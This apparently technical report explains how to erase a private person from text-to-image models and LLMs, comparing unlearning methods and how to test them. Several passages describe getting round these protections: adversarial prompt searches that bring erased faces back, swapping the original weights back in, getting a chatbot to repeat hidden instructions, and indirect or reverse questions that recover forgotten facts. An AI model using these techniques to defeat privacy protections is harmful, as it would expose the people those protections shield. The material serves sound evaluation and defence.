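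Several methods try to find these neighbouring inputs before an attacker does. AdvUnlearn, published in 2024, extends ESD. As Li, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *AEGIS*, an attack prompt is the solution to

c\* = argmin_c ‖ε_θ(z_t | c) − ε₀(z_t | c_e)‖²

Here ε₀ is the original model's prediction when it receives the erased name c_e, and ε_θ is the edited model's prediction when it receives some other input c. The search looks for the input that makes the edited model behave most like the original model did with the name. AdvUnlearn replaces the name in the erasing target with this input and trains the model on it. The training also penalizes changes in the model's behaviour on a list of subjects to keep. AdvUnlearn's developers tried the procedure on different parts of Stable Diffusion 1.4, and *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) reports that the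 model resisted attacks best when they applied the procedure to the text encoder.

RECE, also from 2024, does something similar with formulas. It edits the cross-attention matrices roughly as UCE does, calculates a text vector that would make the edited model produce the subject again, erases that vector too, and repeats. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) ran it with three rounds. STEREO (2025) instead first collects vectors that revive the subject and then erases them, using other concepts as anchors to preserve the rest of the model.

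These methods protect against inputs similar to the ones the search found. For Odile, the search might find misspellings of her name or nonsense strings that produce a similar vector. It might not find a photograph of her that a user uploads.

They can also do more damage to unrelated subjects. Li and colleagues describe this as a trade-off with resistance to attacks, and Pham and colleagues offer an explanation. When a model draws Barack Obama, it often adds a business suit or an American flag. If training pushes the whole picture towards something generic, the suit and the flag change too, because nothing in the training target identifies which part of the picture is Obama.

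Pham and colleagues instead train on pairs of prompts with the same context. "Odile Marchetti waving" and "a woman waving" differ only in Odile, so she is the only difference left to learn. They tested this by erasing five everyday objects and checking whether a classifier could still recognize others. With AdvUnlearn alone, the erasure succeeded every time, but the classifier's first guess was right for 45.9% of the pictures of retained objects. Adding the paired prompts raised this to 73.2%, and the erasure still succeeded 98.8% of the time.

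### Changing only the text encoder

*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains only the text encoder and leaves the image generator unchanged. It uses pairs of prompts in which one names the person, such as "Odile Marchetti in a café", and the other substitutes a generic description, such as "a woman in a café". A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the text vectors of the named prompts from those of the substitute prompts, while the text encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. A penalty keeps the vectors for the substitute prompts close to their original values. Training takes a few seconds.

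Farashah and colleagues back this with a mathematical bound. Let R(name) be the probability that a prompt with the name produces the person, and R(substitute) the same probability for the substitute prompts. Then

R(name) ≤ R(substitute) + d/2

where d is twice the largest gap that any classifier, from a sufficiently rich class, can find between the two sets of vectors. Suppose the substitute prompts produce Odile's face in 0.1% of pictures, and the best classifier labels 52% of the name vectors and 48% of the substitute vectors as "Odile". The gap is 4 percentage points, so d is 0.08 and the bound is 0.1% + 4% = 4.1%. Even a classifier that does barely better than chance thus leaves the guarantee far above 1 in 1,000.

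The bound covers only prompts like those in the training pairs. It also assumes the best possible classifier. The discriminator may be weaker than that, so its failure to distinguish the two sets of vectors does not prove that they are the same.

TEA works on models with very different denoisers, because nearly all of them receive text through an encoder. Farashah and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3.5. But TEA leaves the denoiser unchanged, so if the weights are public, a user can replace the edited text encoder with the original and generate images of Odile again. A customer who can only send prompts to Burin 4 can't do this, so TEA suits a claim about black-box access much better than one about published weights.

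### Models that take a face instead of a name

Some image models never receive the person's name. Arc2Face generates new pictures of a person from a face embedding, a list of 512 numbers that a face-recognition network computes from a photograph. The program inserts these numbers into a fixed prompt where a word would normally go. Blocking the words "Odile Marchetti" therefore doesn't stop someone from uploading a photograph of Odile and generating new pictures of her.

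Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues (2026), in *PIU*, adapted ESD to this situation. The original ESD pushes away from the prediction for an empty prompt, but in a face model an empty condition still gives a generic face, and steering by it can damage features that have nothing to do with identity. PIU replaces it with another person, the anchor. The model learns to predict

ε\*(z_t, t, c_a) − η · [ε\*(z_t, t, c_f) − ε\*(z_t, t, c_a)]

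where c_f is the face to forget and c_a is the anchor's face. Given Odile's embedding, the trained model should then draw someone who resembles the anchor.

Training changes almost nothing if the anchor looks too much like Odile, and it may distort the pictures if the two are too different. Cancino Estrada and colleagues found that a cosine similarity of about 0.2 worked best, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

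The training also uses mixtures of several embeddings of the person, so that the edit covers a small region of embedding space around the face and not just one photograph. A second training term, with ten times the weight, preserves other people's faces. The edit changes 4.29% of the model's parameters, in the cross-attention layers that respond most strongly to identity.

It is doubtful whether this counts as forgetting. Arc2Face is designed to draw whichever face the user supplies, so a version trained without any picture of Odile might still draw her from a good photograph. The embedding is *supplied information*, meaning that the tester provides it and it could produce a likeness even if the model has no memory of the person. PIU is better understood as an exception built into the model, which redirects one region of face space to somebody else. That may be what Odile wants if she fears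 deepfakes, but it doesn't show that her photographs have stopped influencing the weights. Her sister's face may also lie close enough to the same region to be harmed by the edit.

### Filters and other removable parts

All the methods so far change the stored weights. The first public version of Stable Diffusion instead came with a separate filter that censored pictures when it detected nudity. Gandikota and colleagues note that users could easily switch this filter off because the code and weights were public. Users could do the same with a filter that compared each finished picture with Odile's face.

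Safe Latent Diffusion steers each picture away from an unwanted subject during generation, without changing the model's weights. Other methods attach a small extra network to the middle of the model. In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) call these methods and filters external, and point out that removing the added part restores the model's original behaviour.

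Kumar and colleagues' own method, BLOCK, replaces the narrow layer that carries all text information from the text encoder to the generator in current image models. They train a substitute that reproduces this layer's output but breaks it down into many separate features, only a few of which are active for any given word. They then redirect the features associated with the unwanted subject. Nobody can simply delete the new layer, because the model would stop working.

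A user can download the original layer of FLUX.1-dev, one of the models Kumar and colleagues tested, and could presumably put it back into the edited model. Their description of the removal as persistent even for someone with the weights is therefore too strong when the original model is also public. BLOCK gives better protection when a developer publishes only the edited version, though even then the generator behind the layer has not changed.

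If customers can reach a service only through an app or an API, an external filter lets the developer add a name or correct a mistake in seconds, without making the model worse at generating other people's faces.

### Damage to other faces

When Lu and colleagues used MACE to erase 100 celebrities, they erased Bill Clinton but wanted to keep the actor Bill Murray. Murray was hard to preserve because the two men share a first name. An edit aimed at "Bill Clinton" also affects "Bill", and the early stages of generation are similar for both men because the picture is only a rough face at that point. MACE therefore concentrates its training on the later stages. The published example pictures still show Murray, but recognition across all 100 retained celebrities fell from 93.88% to 84.56%.

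Damage is easier to see when both people should be in the same picture. Shi, Farashah and colleagues (2026) used prompts of the form "an image of [erased person] and [retained person]" in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. An automatic classifier then checked who was recognizable. With Bill Clinton as the erased person, the results included:

| Method | Clinton recognized | Retained person recognized |
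|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 0.00% | 14.67% |
| RECE | 0.00% | 20.00% |
| ESD-x | 4.00% | 46.00% |
| UCE | 0.00% | 58.67% |
| MACE | 8.00% | 65.33% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 2.67% | 94.67% |
| NLCE | 1.33% | 96.67% |

NLCE, a method proposed by Shi and colleagues, searches the picture for areas where the erased person still has an effect and removes features only there. It also strengthens the vectors of related subjects that the edit might otherwise weaken.

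ESD-u removed Clinton completely, but his companion was recognizable in only about one picture in seven. The figures vary with the target. When Shi and colleagues erased Anna Kendrick, MACE preserved the other person 78% of the time. They don't report how often the unedited model drew the second person correctly, so erasure may not have caused all the failures, though the high scores at the bottom of the table show that drawing the second person correctly was possible.

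The two methods with those scores work during generation and leave the stored weights unchanged. Of the seven methods, they do the least damage to the model's images of other people. But anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave them out, so a developer who plans to publish the weights can't rely on them.

Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, blame features that all faces have in common. The vector for Odile's name contains what is particular to her but also what makes a picture look like a face, and subtracting the whole vector weakens everyone. Their method, CARE, records vectors for a small set of subjects to keep and computes a more selective direction to subtract:

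d = (BᵀB / M + γI)⁻¹ t

where t is the vector for the erased person, the rows of B are the vectors for the M subjects to keep, and γ controls the balance. The formula shrinks the parts of t that are prominent in the retained subjects. With a very large γ, the correction disappears and the method subtracts the original vector. CARE also works only during generation, so it has the same weakness as NLCE once the weights are public.

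A test of Odile's removal should therefore include people whose names or faces resemble hers, such as other Odiles, other Marchettis, her sister and other elderly women. Averages over unrelated celebrities could miss any effect on them.

### What researchers have shown on newer models

Most of the evidence about named people comes from old open models. Lu and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022, and so did Upman and colleagues in 2026. Kumar and colleagues note that most evaluations of training-based methods still use models with a U-Net, the older type of denoiser.

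Methods that work on one image model don't always work on another. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) reports that the original ESD is incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3. That model uses flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity (the direction from noise towards a picture) instead of the noise. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes how researchers have since adapted ESD's target to velocities and added a penalty on attention to the erased name. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) instead treats erasure in flow-matching models as a problem of maximizing a reward.

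On SDXL, Deng and colleagues compared eight earlier methods with their own. They erased everyday objects from a set of ten classes and counted how often a classifier still found them under ordinary prompts:

| Method | Erased objects recognized on SDXL |
|---|---|
| Unedited model | 87.23% |
| ESD | 77.83% |
| STEREO | 72.15% |
| AdvUnlearn | 69.32% |
| MACE | 64.34% |
| AVCE | 8.15% |
| UCE and RECE | 0% |

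UCE and RECE scored zero, the best possible score, because the edited models no longer produced usable pictures. MACE, which had cut recognition of 100 celebrities to 4.31% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, failed to remove most of the objects. This contrast is a good reason to test MACE on faces in SDXL, but it doesn't prove that MACE would fail there, because the two experiments used different subjects and models.

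Deng and colleagues also tested AVCE on FLUX, but they erased only objects, nudity and artistic styles, not people. Kumar and colleagues tested BLOCK on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.1-dev and Infinity, a model that builds pictures by predicting tokens at increasing levels of detail. On FLUX, BLOCK beat earlier methods at removing styles by up to 21 percentage points, but Kumar and colleagues tested it only on styles and objects. A face is harder to remove than a style because the edit must remove one arrangement of features while leaving thousands of very similar ones unchanged. If Burin 4 resembles FLUX, its developer can cite these papers to justify its choice of method, but will have to test on Burin 4 itself whether the method removes Odile's face.

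## How a person is removed from a language model

To stop Burin's chatbot from revealing Odile's diagnosis, the developer usually trains it a little further on two collections of text. The forget set contains questions about her with their true answers. The *retain set* contains material that the model should still handle as before, such as questions about other sculptors. Most methods look for weights that make this sum small:

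forget loss + λ · retain loss

A loss is a number that training is meant to lower, and λ sets the weight given to the retain set. The retain loss is usually the ordinary training error on the retain set, so the methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

### Running the training backwards

Ordinary training raises π_θ(y|x), the probability that a model with weights θ gives to answer y after question x. *Gradient ascent* lowers it instead, using the forget loss

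log π_θ(y|x)

averaged over the forget set. *Gradient difference* is gradient ascent with a retain loss added.

The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. Even after the probability of "silicosis" has fallen to one in a million, a further fall improves the loss, so training keeps changing the weights. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports the result on TOFU, a benchmark in which researchers teach a model facts about 200 invented authors and then make it forget some of them. With gradient ascent alone, the model's general performance soon dropped to zero and it produced gibberish. Stopping early can prevent this, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in when to stop.

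A retain loss helps only partly. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) made a model forget ten of the authors in its training data. Gradient ascent cut the model's general performance score from 0.62 to 0.00, while gradient difference, which adds a retain loss, cut it to 0.56. But a statistical test still easily distinguished both edited models from one trained without the ten authors.

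### Adding a brake

Zhang and colleagues proposed *negative preference optimization* (NPO), which they adapted from a method for training chatbots on pairs of better and worse answers. NPO has only the worse answer, the one to forget. Its loss is

(2/β) · log(1 + (π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))^β)

where π_ref is the original model's probability and β controls how soon the brake takes effect. This loss can't fall below zero. Each training step is a gradient-ascent step multiplied by

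W = 2π_θ^β / (π_θ^β + π_ref^β)

At the start, the two probabilities are equal, so W is 1. Once the answer is much less likely than it was at the start, W approaches 0 and the example has almost no further effect on the weights.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) reports that gradient ascent removes the targeted data more strongly than NPO does, so NPO's advantage is that it changes the model less. When Zhang and colleagues made a model forget 20 of the 200 authors, NPO with a retain loss was the only method they tried that both passed the comparison with a retrained model and largely preserved general performance.

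### A worked example

Ilse Varga is an invented author whose father kept bees. Asked "What did Ilse Varga's father do for a living?", a model answers "beekeeper" with a probability of 90%. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that a single score z determines this probability through p = 1/(1 + e^−z), so 90% corresponds to a score of 2.2. A gradient-ascent step of size 10 lowers the score by 10 × (1 − p), and an NPO step lowers it by W times that amount. With β = 1, the first four steps are:

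| Step | Gradient ascent: score | Gradient ascent: probability | NPO: W | NPO: score | NPO: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.2 | 90% | – | 2.2 | 90% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 77% | 1.00 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 2 | −1.1 | 25% | 0.92 | −0.9 | 28% |
| 3 | −8.7 | 0.02% | 0.48 | −4.4 | 1.3% |
| 4 | −18.7 | under 0.000001% | 0.03 | −4.6 | 1.0% |

From here on, gradient ascent lowers the score by another 10 at every step, although the answer is already gone. NPO hardly changes it.

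In practice β is smaller. Fan and colleagues tried values between 0.05 and 0.2 for NPO. The brake still works because real answers are longer, and an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each of 20 tokens falls from nearly 100% to 32%, the answer becomes about ten billion times less likely. With β = 0.1, W is then about 0.19.

Now a user asks, "How did Ilse Varga's dad earn his living?" The model never trained on this wording, so its answer changes only as much as its representations of this question and the original overlap. If the overlap is one half, the score for the paraphrase falls half as far. The probability of "beekeeper" then falls from 90% to 85% after one NPO step and to 23% after four, compared with 1% after four steps for the original question. An indirect question, such as one about the father of the woman who wrote a certain novel, might have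 an overlap of only a tenth, and the model would still answer "beekeeper" 82% of the time after four steps.

Overlap also damages answers about other people. If another author's father kept bees too, and a question about him has the same overlap of one half, the probability of its correct answer also falls to 23%. The retain loss is meant to raise such probabilities again, but it can do so directly only for questions the developer included.

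The target for the probability of a correct answer should not be zero, because some answers are easy to guess and parts of many answers repeat the question. In Fan and colleagues' experiment, this probability, adjusted for length, was 0.99 in the original model and still 0.15 in the model trained without the ten authors.

### Well-learned facts and replacement answers

Because W starts at 1 for every example, NPO initially gives facts that the model barely learned the same weight as those it learned well. To test the effect of this, Fan and colleagues trained a model on half of a forget set and then used NPO to unlearn both halves. They scored each half by comparing the edited model with a retrained one, counting a score above 0.05 as a pass. NPO passed with 0.47 on the half that the model had not been trained on, but failed with 0.00 on the half that it had memorized.

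Their alternative, SimNPO, drops the original model from the formula and divides by the answer's length |y|:

−(2/β) · log σ(−(β/|y|) · log π_θ(y|x))

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). It scored 0.70 on both halves. In another test, NPO did worse on short answers (0.58) than on long ones (0.81). Odile's diagnosis is a one-word answer that the model may know well, so a good average over all the facts about her would say little about it.

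NPO and SimNPO push the true answer down without giving the model anything to say instead. Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024), in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, found that models often fill the gap with nonsense or contradict the question. Their method, AltPO, pairs each true answer y_f with an invented but plausible alternative y_a and uses the forget loss

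−(2/β) · log σ(β log[π_θ(y_a|x) / π_ref(y_a|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_f|x) / π_ref(y_f|x)])

For Ilse Varga, the alternatives might be "tailor" and "postman". After a model had unlearned 20 authors, a second language model judged whether its answers about them were sensible and consistent with the questions. AltPO scored 0.86 out of 1 and NPO scored 0.20. The push against the true answer was essential, because training on the alternatives alone left the model clearly different from a retrained one.

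Inventing a new job for an invented author's father harms nobody, but using AltPO on Odile would mean training a model to say falsely that a living woman has asthma, which could lead to a complaint like Arve Hjalmar Holmen's. Mekala and colleagues recognize the risk of misinformation and use five alternatives per question to make the model less certain of any one, but all five are false.

Methods that don't train the model on alternative answers can also produce false statements about people. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) made models unlearn the facts about Britney Spears's conservatorship, the legal guardianship that controlled her affairs for 13 years. They then asked the models about a well-known incident that preceded the conservatorship. The NPO model invented a sex scandal, and the gradient-difference model invented abuse allegations. A developer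 could count either answer as successful forgetting, since neither contains the true fact.

### Scrambling the internal activity

*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) targets a layer in the middle of the network instead of the answer. It comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), whose purpose was to remove knowledge useful for building weapons. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) gives its loss, averaged over both sets, as

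‖h_θ(x_f) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h_θ(x_r) − h_ref(x_r)‖²

Here h(x) is the list of numbers that represents a text x at the chosen layer, u is a random direction that stays fixed throughout training, and c is its strength. The first term pushes the representations of all texts in the forget set towards the same meaningless point. The second keeps the representations of retained texts close to those in the original model, and α balances the two terms.

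An early version of the method in *The WMDP Benchmark* changed only the chosen layer and the two before it. All later layers kept their original weights and received scrambled input when the text concerned the subject being removed.

*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes the random direction as unselective and proposes changing the features that matter most for the forget set instead. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes another variant, which adjusts the strength c to the size of the original activity.

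An RMU edit can be triggered by a word instead of a subject. When Peleg and colleagues used RMU to unlearn the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster, the edited model broke down at every capitalized "Challenger" but not at "challenger" in lower case. It produced gibberish even when they asked which letter of the word is the first to appear twice. An edit aimed at "Marchetti" could likewise damage answers about other people with that name and fail when a user types "marchetti".

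### Editing single facts

Fact-editing methods treat knowledge as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Odile Marchetti, suffers from, silicosis). Each layer of the network contains a matrix W that turns an input vector, the key, into an output that carries some of what the model knows about the subject. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroUnlearn*, look for a new matrix W̃ that minimizes

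‖M_fᵀ W̃ K_f‖² + ‖W̃ K_f − M_n‖² + ‖W̃ K₀ − M₀‖²

where K_f and M_f hold the keys and old outputs for the facts to forget. The first term removes any overlap between the new output and the old one. The second redirects the keys to a neutral output M_n, such as the one for the marker that ends a text. The third keeps the right outputs M₀ for the keys K₀ of 100,000 pieces of general knowledge. This resembles UCE's formula for image models, with an extra term against the old output.

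Lin and colleagues build the first term into the solution and obtain an exact formula for the edit. The formula suits a handful of facts, because each fact removes a direction from what the layer can output. For larger batches, they return to gradual training.

Their procedure computes the key from the subject's name, preceded by random text, and leaves out the relation. An edit aimed at Odile's illness might therefore also change what the model says about her birthplace or career. The model might also still name her when asked which retired carver has silicosis, since that question doesn't contain her name and produces a different key. As Xu and colleagues put it, replacing an association supports a removal claim only to the extent that someone has tested what remains of the old one.

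### Leaving the weights alone

The option that requires the fewest resources is a hidden instruction telling the chatbot not to discuss Odile's health. In their review of earlier work, Mekala and colleagues describe a version that puts the whole list of things to forget into the prompt. The prompt then contains her diagnosis, so anyone who gets the chatbot to repeat its instructions can read it. A *soft prompt* replaces the written instruction with a few trained vectors that the system attaches to every question. Other systems use a classifier to recognize questions about the forbidden subject and determine how the chatbot should respond.

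A system can also correct the model's word probabilities as it writes. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) describes a method that trains an assistant model to remember the forget set and little else, then subtracts the assistant's scores for each word from the main model's. If the assistant gives "silicosis" a high score, the subtraction makes the word unlikely. The method is easy to reverse and does little damage to other answers, but the developer has to keep a second model trained to remember details of Odile's private life.

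GapVeil, from Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, goes further and keeps the original model in service:

1. The original model drafts an answer.
2. The system calculates how much more likely the draft is under the original model than under an unlearned copy.
3. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the system discards the draft, blocks the content words in it and asks the original model for another.

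"Silicosis" would fail this check because only the original model assigns it a high probability. Tiwary and colleagues added GapVeil to eleven unlearning methods, and on average the systems forgot the targeted authors about as well as a retrained model. But the main model, which writes the answers, has forgotten nothing, so anyone who can run it without these additions gets its original answers back, as with filters on image models.

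### Why a person is harder to remove than a sentence

A developer who wants a model to forget one sentence can train against it, but facts about a person also appear in texts about other people. Suppose that Odile's sister, Agathe, once told a newspaper that she was caring for a sister with silicosis. The article doesn't name Odile, so a search for her name would miss it. If the model has also learned that Odile is Agathe's sister, a user can obtain the diagnosis by asking about Agathe. An article about dust levels at Odile's old workshop might also lead to the diagnosis if the model has retained information about who fell ill there.

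Any model could make the guess about a stone carver with a cough, but this inference combines facts the model has stored about one particular family. The developer could prevent this inference by making the model forget that the women are sisters, but that would also remove a fact about Agathe, who hasn't asked for anything to be removed.

Peleg and colleagues call this an asymmetric problem. The facts to forget form a short list, but forgetting must hold for every way of asking about them. The facts to keep include everything else the model knows, so nobody can list them all. Their test collection, SUITE, covers the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. In the last two cases the model should lose sensitive details about a person but keep the rest. Each topic has 25 facts and three kinds of question:

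- A **direct** question names the topic and asks for the fact, such as how many seconds after liftoff Challenger broke apart.
- A **reverse** question gives the fact and asks for the topic, such as which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff.
- An **indirect** question leaves out the name and requires an extra step, such as how many seconds into the flight the disaster of January 1986 occurred.

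Peleg and colleagues reworded each question 15 times and counted a fact as forgotten only if no version revealed it. They first trained a small Llama model to forget the Challenger facts using only direct questions, as an earlier benchmark had done, and then repeated the training with reverse questions and a more varied retain set. Indirect questions appeared only in the tests. The table shows the percentage of facts that the model still revealed:

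| Method | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse | Any question | Any question, after broader training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 92% | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient difference | 0% | 12% | 8% | 16% | 4% |
| NPO | 16% | 28% | 92% | 96% | 12% |
| RMU | 4% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| JensUn++ | 0% | 0% | 4% | 4% | 0% |

When tested only with direct questions, RMU appeared to have removed 96% of the facts, but other questions could retrieve every one of them. NPO failed mostly on reverse questions, and training on a broader set of questions fixed most of those failures. The choice of training questions mattered at least as much as the choice of method, except for RMU, which broader training didn't help.

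The narrow training also removed knowledge that should have stayed. The unedited model correctly answered 44% of the questions about the shuttle's history apart from the disaster. After narrow training, it answered 16% correctly with NPO and 0% with each of the other three methods in the table. For Odile, the equivalent would be a chatbot that no longer reveals her illness but has also lost the fact that she carved stone.

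General performance scores can hide this kind of damage. In Fan and colleagues' TOFU experiment, NPO lowered the overall score only from 0.62 to 0.57. But when the model was asked about the other invented authors, whom it was supposed to remember, the overlap between its answers and the correct ones fell from 0.98 to 0.47. Answers about real authors barely changed. Only one of the eleven methods that Tiwary and colleagues tested on TOFU met their standard for retained knowledge.

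JensUn++, Peleg and colleagues' own method, trains the model to reply that it can't verify the information. Some training examples include the beginning of the true answer, so that the model learns to break off and refuse. On retained questions, the training keeps the model's word probabilities close to the original. After unlearning all four topics in turn, the Llama model revealed 3% of the targeted facts, compared with 29% with NPO, and still answered 38.7% of the questions closest to the forgotten facts.

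The model revealed none of the facts about the shuttle, Salem or Jobs, but it still revealed three of the 25 facts (12%) about Spears's conservatorship. JensUn++ also works by teaching the model to refuse, so its good scores are evidence that it suppressed the facts thoroughly, not that it erased them.

Forgetting may be easier for private individuals. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, doubt that it makes sense for a model to forget a former president, who appears in countless documents. They are more optimistic about people who appear only a few times in the training data, and designed their invented authors to resemble them. But the experimenters wrote everything the model knew about those authors, whereas nobody has a complete list of the texts that mention Odile or lead to her through someone else.

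Burin's developer can at least look for the obvious connections before training starts. The forget set should approach Odile's diagnosis from both directions, and the retain set should cover her carvings, Agathe's own life, other people called Marchetti and silicosis as a disease. The developer should keep the indirect questions, such as those about Agathe's sister or the old workshop, out of training, as Peleg and colleagues did. If the model is trained on them, its answers can't show whether the forgetting extends to questions nobody anticipated.

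## Testing whether the person still appears in ordinary use

After editing Burin 4's image model and chatbot, the developer has to find out whether Odile still appears in their output. The easiest tests use *ordinary prompts*, requests a normal user might make without trying to defeat the removal. If she doesn't appear, the result supports a claim of suppression, but her face may still be in the weights. If her face keeps appearing, the claim is false and the developer can skip the attacks that take more work.

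The developer should also give every prompt to the unedited model. If neither model draws Odile, the result is not evidence of removal.

### Choosing prompts for the image model

"A portrait of Odile Marchetti" tests only the input that the edit targeted. A fuller set would also cover other routes to her face:

| Kind of prompt | Example | What a likeness would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "a photo of Odile Marchetti in a café" | The edit failed on its own target |
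| Other spelling or former name | "Odile Marcheti at her workbench" | The edit covers only one spelling |
| Scene with other people | "Odile Marchetti and her sister at a market" | The edit weakens when the prompt includes someone else |
| Role | "the stone carver who restored the abbey door" | Other words still lead to her face |
| Description without a name | "an old woman with cropped white hair and a crooked nose" | The model still draws her, or the likeness is a coincidence |

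The claim about Burin 4 covers only users who give no hint about Odile's trade, so it wouldn't be disproved if the role prompt produced her likeness. The developer should still report that result separately so readers can see how narrow the claim is.

Researchers have seldom tested the erasure of people this widely. Lu and colleagues tested synonyms mainly on objects, because most celebrities have no agreed synonyms. The best evidence that wording matters also comes from objects. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) used 5,056 prompts that combine 79 objects with sizes, colors and materials, such as "a small red wooden car". The researchers applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion and generated four pictures per prompt. Automatic classifiers still found the erased object in 23% to 35% of the pictures, compared with about 92% for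 the unedited model. When the researchers erased a whole category, such as vehicles, members such as cars still appeared more than 80% of the time. The prompts didn't include people, so these results don't give a rate for faces, but a prompt such as "Odile Marchetti in a red coat, carving limestone" still belongs in the test set.

### Deciding whether a picture shows her

Lu and colleagues scored their pictures with the GIPHY Celebrity Detector, which picks the most likely name from a list of celebrities. Odile isn't on the list, so her tester needs a general face-recognition network such as ArcFace. The tester averages the embeddings of real photographs of Odile and computes the cosine similarity between that average and the embedding of each generated face. A similarity above a threshold counts as a hit.

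Cancino Estrada and colleagues used such similarities to test removal from Arc2Face, the model that draws a face from an embedding. They also calculated a combined score that depends on which known person each picture resembles most. It rises when the removed person stops being the best match and other people remain recognizable. The averages over 50 removed people were:

| Model | Similarity to the removed person | Similarity for retained people | Combined score |
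|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Arc2Face | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| UCE | 0.59 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| WID, an earlier identity-removal method | 0.32 | 0.44 | 49.28 |
| PIU | 0.31 | 0.72 | 88.96 |

UCE lowered the similarity from 0.78 to 0.59, but the combined score hardly moved, which implies that the removed person was nearly always still the best match. A tester who reports only average similarity can therefore make a failed removal look partly successful.

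Lowering the threshold catches more likenesses of Odile but also matches more strangers. When Cancino Estrada and colleagues sorted their photographs by person, they linked faces with a similarity of at least 0.65, but some groups with an average similarity of only 0.4 or 0.5 turned out to show the same person. A threshold of 0.65 could therefore miss some likenesses of Odile. The tester should set the threshold before looking at the edited model's pictures, using photographs of Odile that didn't go into the average and photographs of other women her age, including her sister Agathe. The report should give the rates of missed likenesses and false matches.

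The recognizer should also be independent of the removal. If a developer trains an edit until one recognizer no longer identifies Odile, the edit may only fool that recognizer, and the images may still look like Odile. Arc2Face takes ArcFace's embeddings as input, so Cancino Estrada and colleagues repeated their evaluation with a second network, AdaFace.

People should then look at every picture the recognizer flags and a random sample of the rest, without knowing which model produced them. Farashah and colleagues' work on removing nudity from FLUX shows why this can matter. On one set of attack prompts, a body-part detector flagged 48.10% of the edited model's pictures, but some of those showed clothed people with bare shoulders or midriffs. A second program, which rates whole images for sexual content, flagged 16.46% of the same pictures. The two programs apply different definitions, so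 neither figure is the single right one, and anyone claiming a removal worked has to specify what they used to judge the pictures.

### How many pictures are enough

Suppose that the edited model draws Odile with probability p each time, independently. The chance of seeing no likeness in n pictures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

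With no hits in 250 pictures, the upper bound on the true rate is about 1.2%. The true rate could be zero, but the test can't rule out a rate of one likeness per 84 pictures. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the limit in the claim about Burin 4, the developer needs about 3,000 pictures without a hit.

A rate of 0.1% isn't negligible for a famous person. If users make a million pictures with the name in the prompt, about 1,000 will be likenesses. For Odile, whose name few strangers will type, the same rate may mean one likeness in several years.

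A test that allows no hits is also hard to pass. If the true rate is 1 in 2,000, half the permitted limit, the developer has only a 22% chance of generating 3,000 pictures without a hit. Generating 10,000 pictures and allowing up to four hits gives roughly the same upper bound and raises that chance to 44%. The developer must choose the number of pictures and permitted hits in advance, because someone who keeps adding pictures until the result looks good can eventually pass by luck.

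### Seeds and prompts

The formula requires independent pictures, but pictures made from one prompt with different seeds are independent tests of only that prompt, not of everything users might type. In the extreme case, the wording alone determines whether Odile appears. Five prompts with 50 seeds each then count as five observations, and if Odile appears in none of the pictures, the upper bound is 45% instead of 1.2%.

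Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, measured how much the starting noise matters. They took 200 prompts that tend to produce nudity and ran them through models edited to remove it, first with one fixed seed per prompt and then with 20 random seeds per prompt. A classifier counted the failures. They also looked only at the prompts that had passed with the fixed seed, and measured how often nudity came back with other seeds:

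| Method | Failures, one fixed seed | Failures, 20 seeds | Failures with new seeds, among prompts that first passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-Me-Not | 76% | 81% | 55% |
| UCE | 36% | 33% | 25% |
| MACE | 31% | 31% | 22% |
| ESD | 14% | 13% | 7% |
| SalUn | 2% | 2% | 1% |

Testing one seed per prompt gave a reasonable estimate of the average rate, which extra seeds barely changed, but it could not reliably certify any particular prompt. After MACE, a prompt that had passed still produced nudity in more than a fifth of later pictures. People checked 2,000 pictures per method and largely agreed with the classifier. The study concerns nudity, not faces, and Komaei Koma and colleagues acknowledge that 20 seeds can miss very rare starting noise that brings the subject back.

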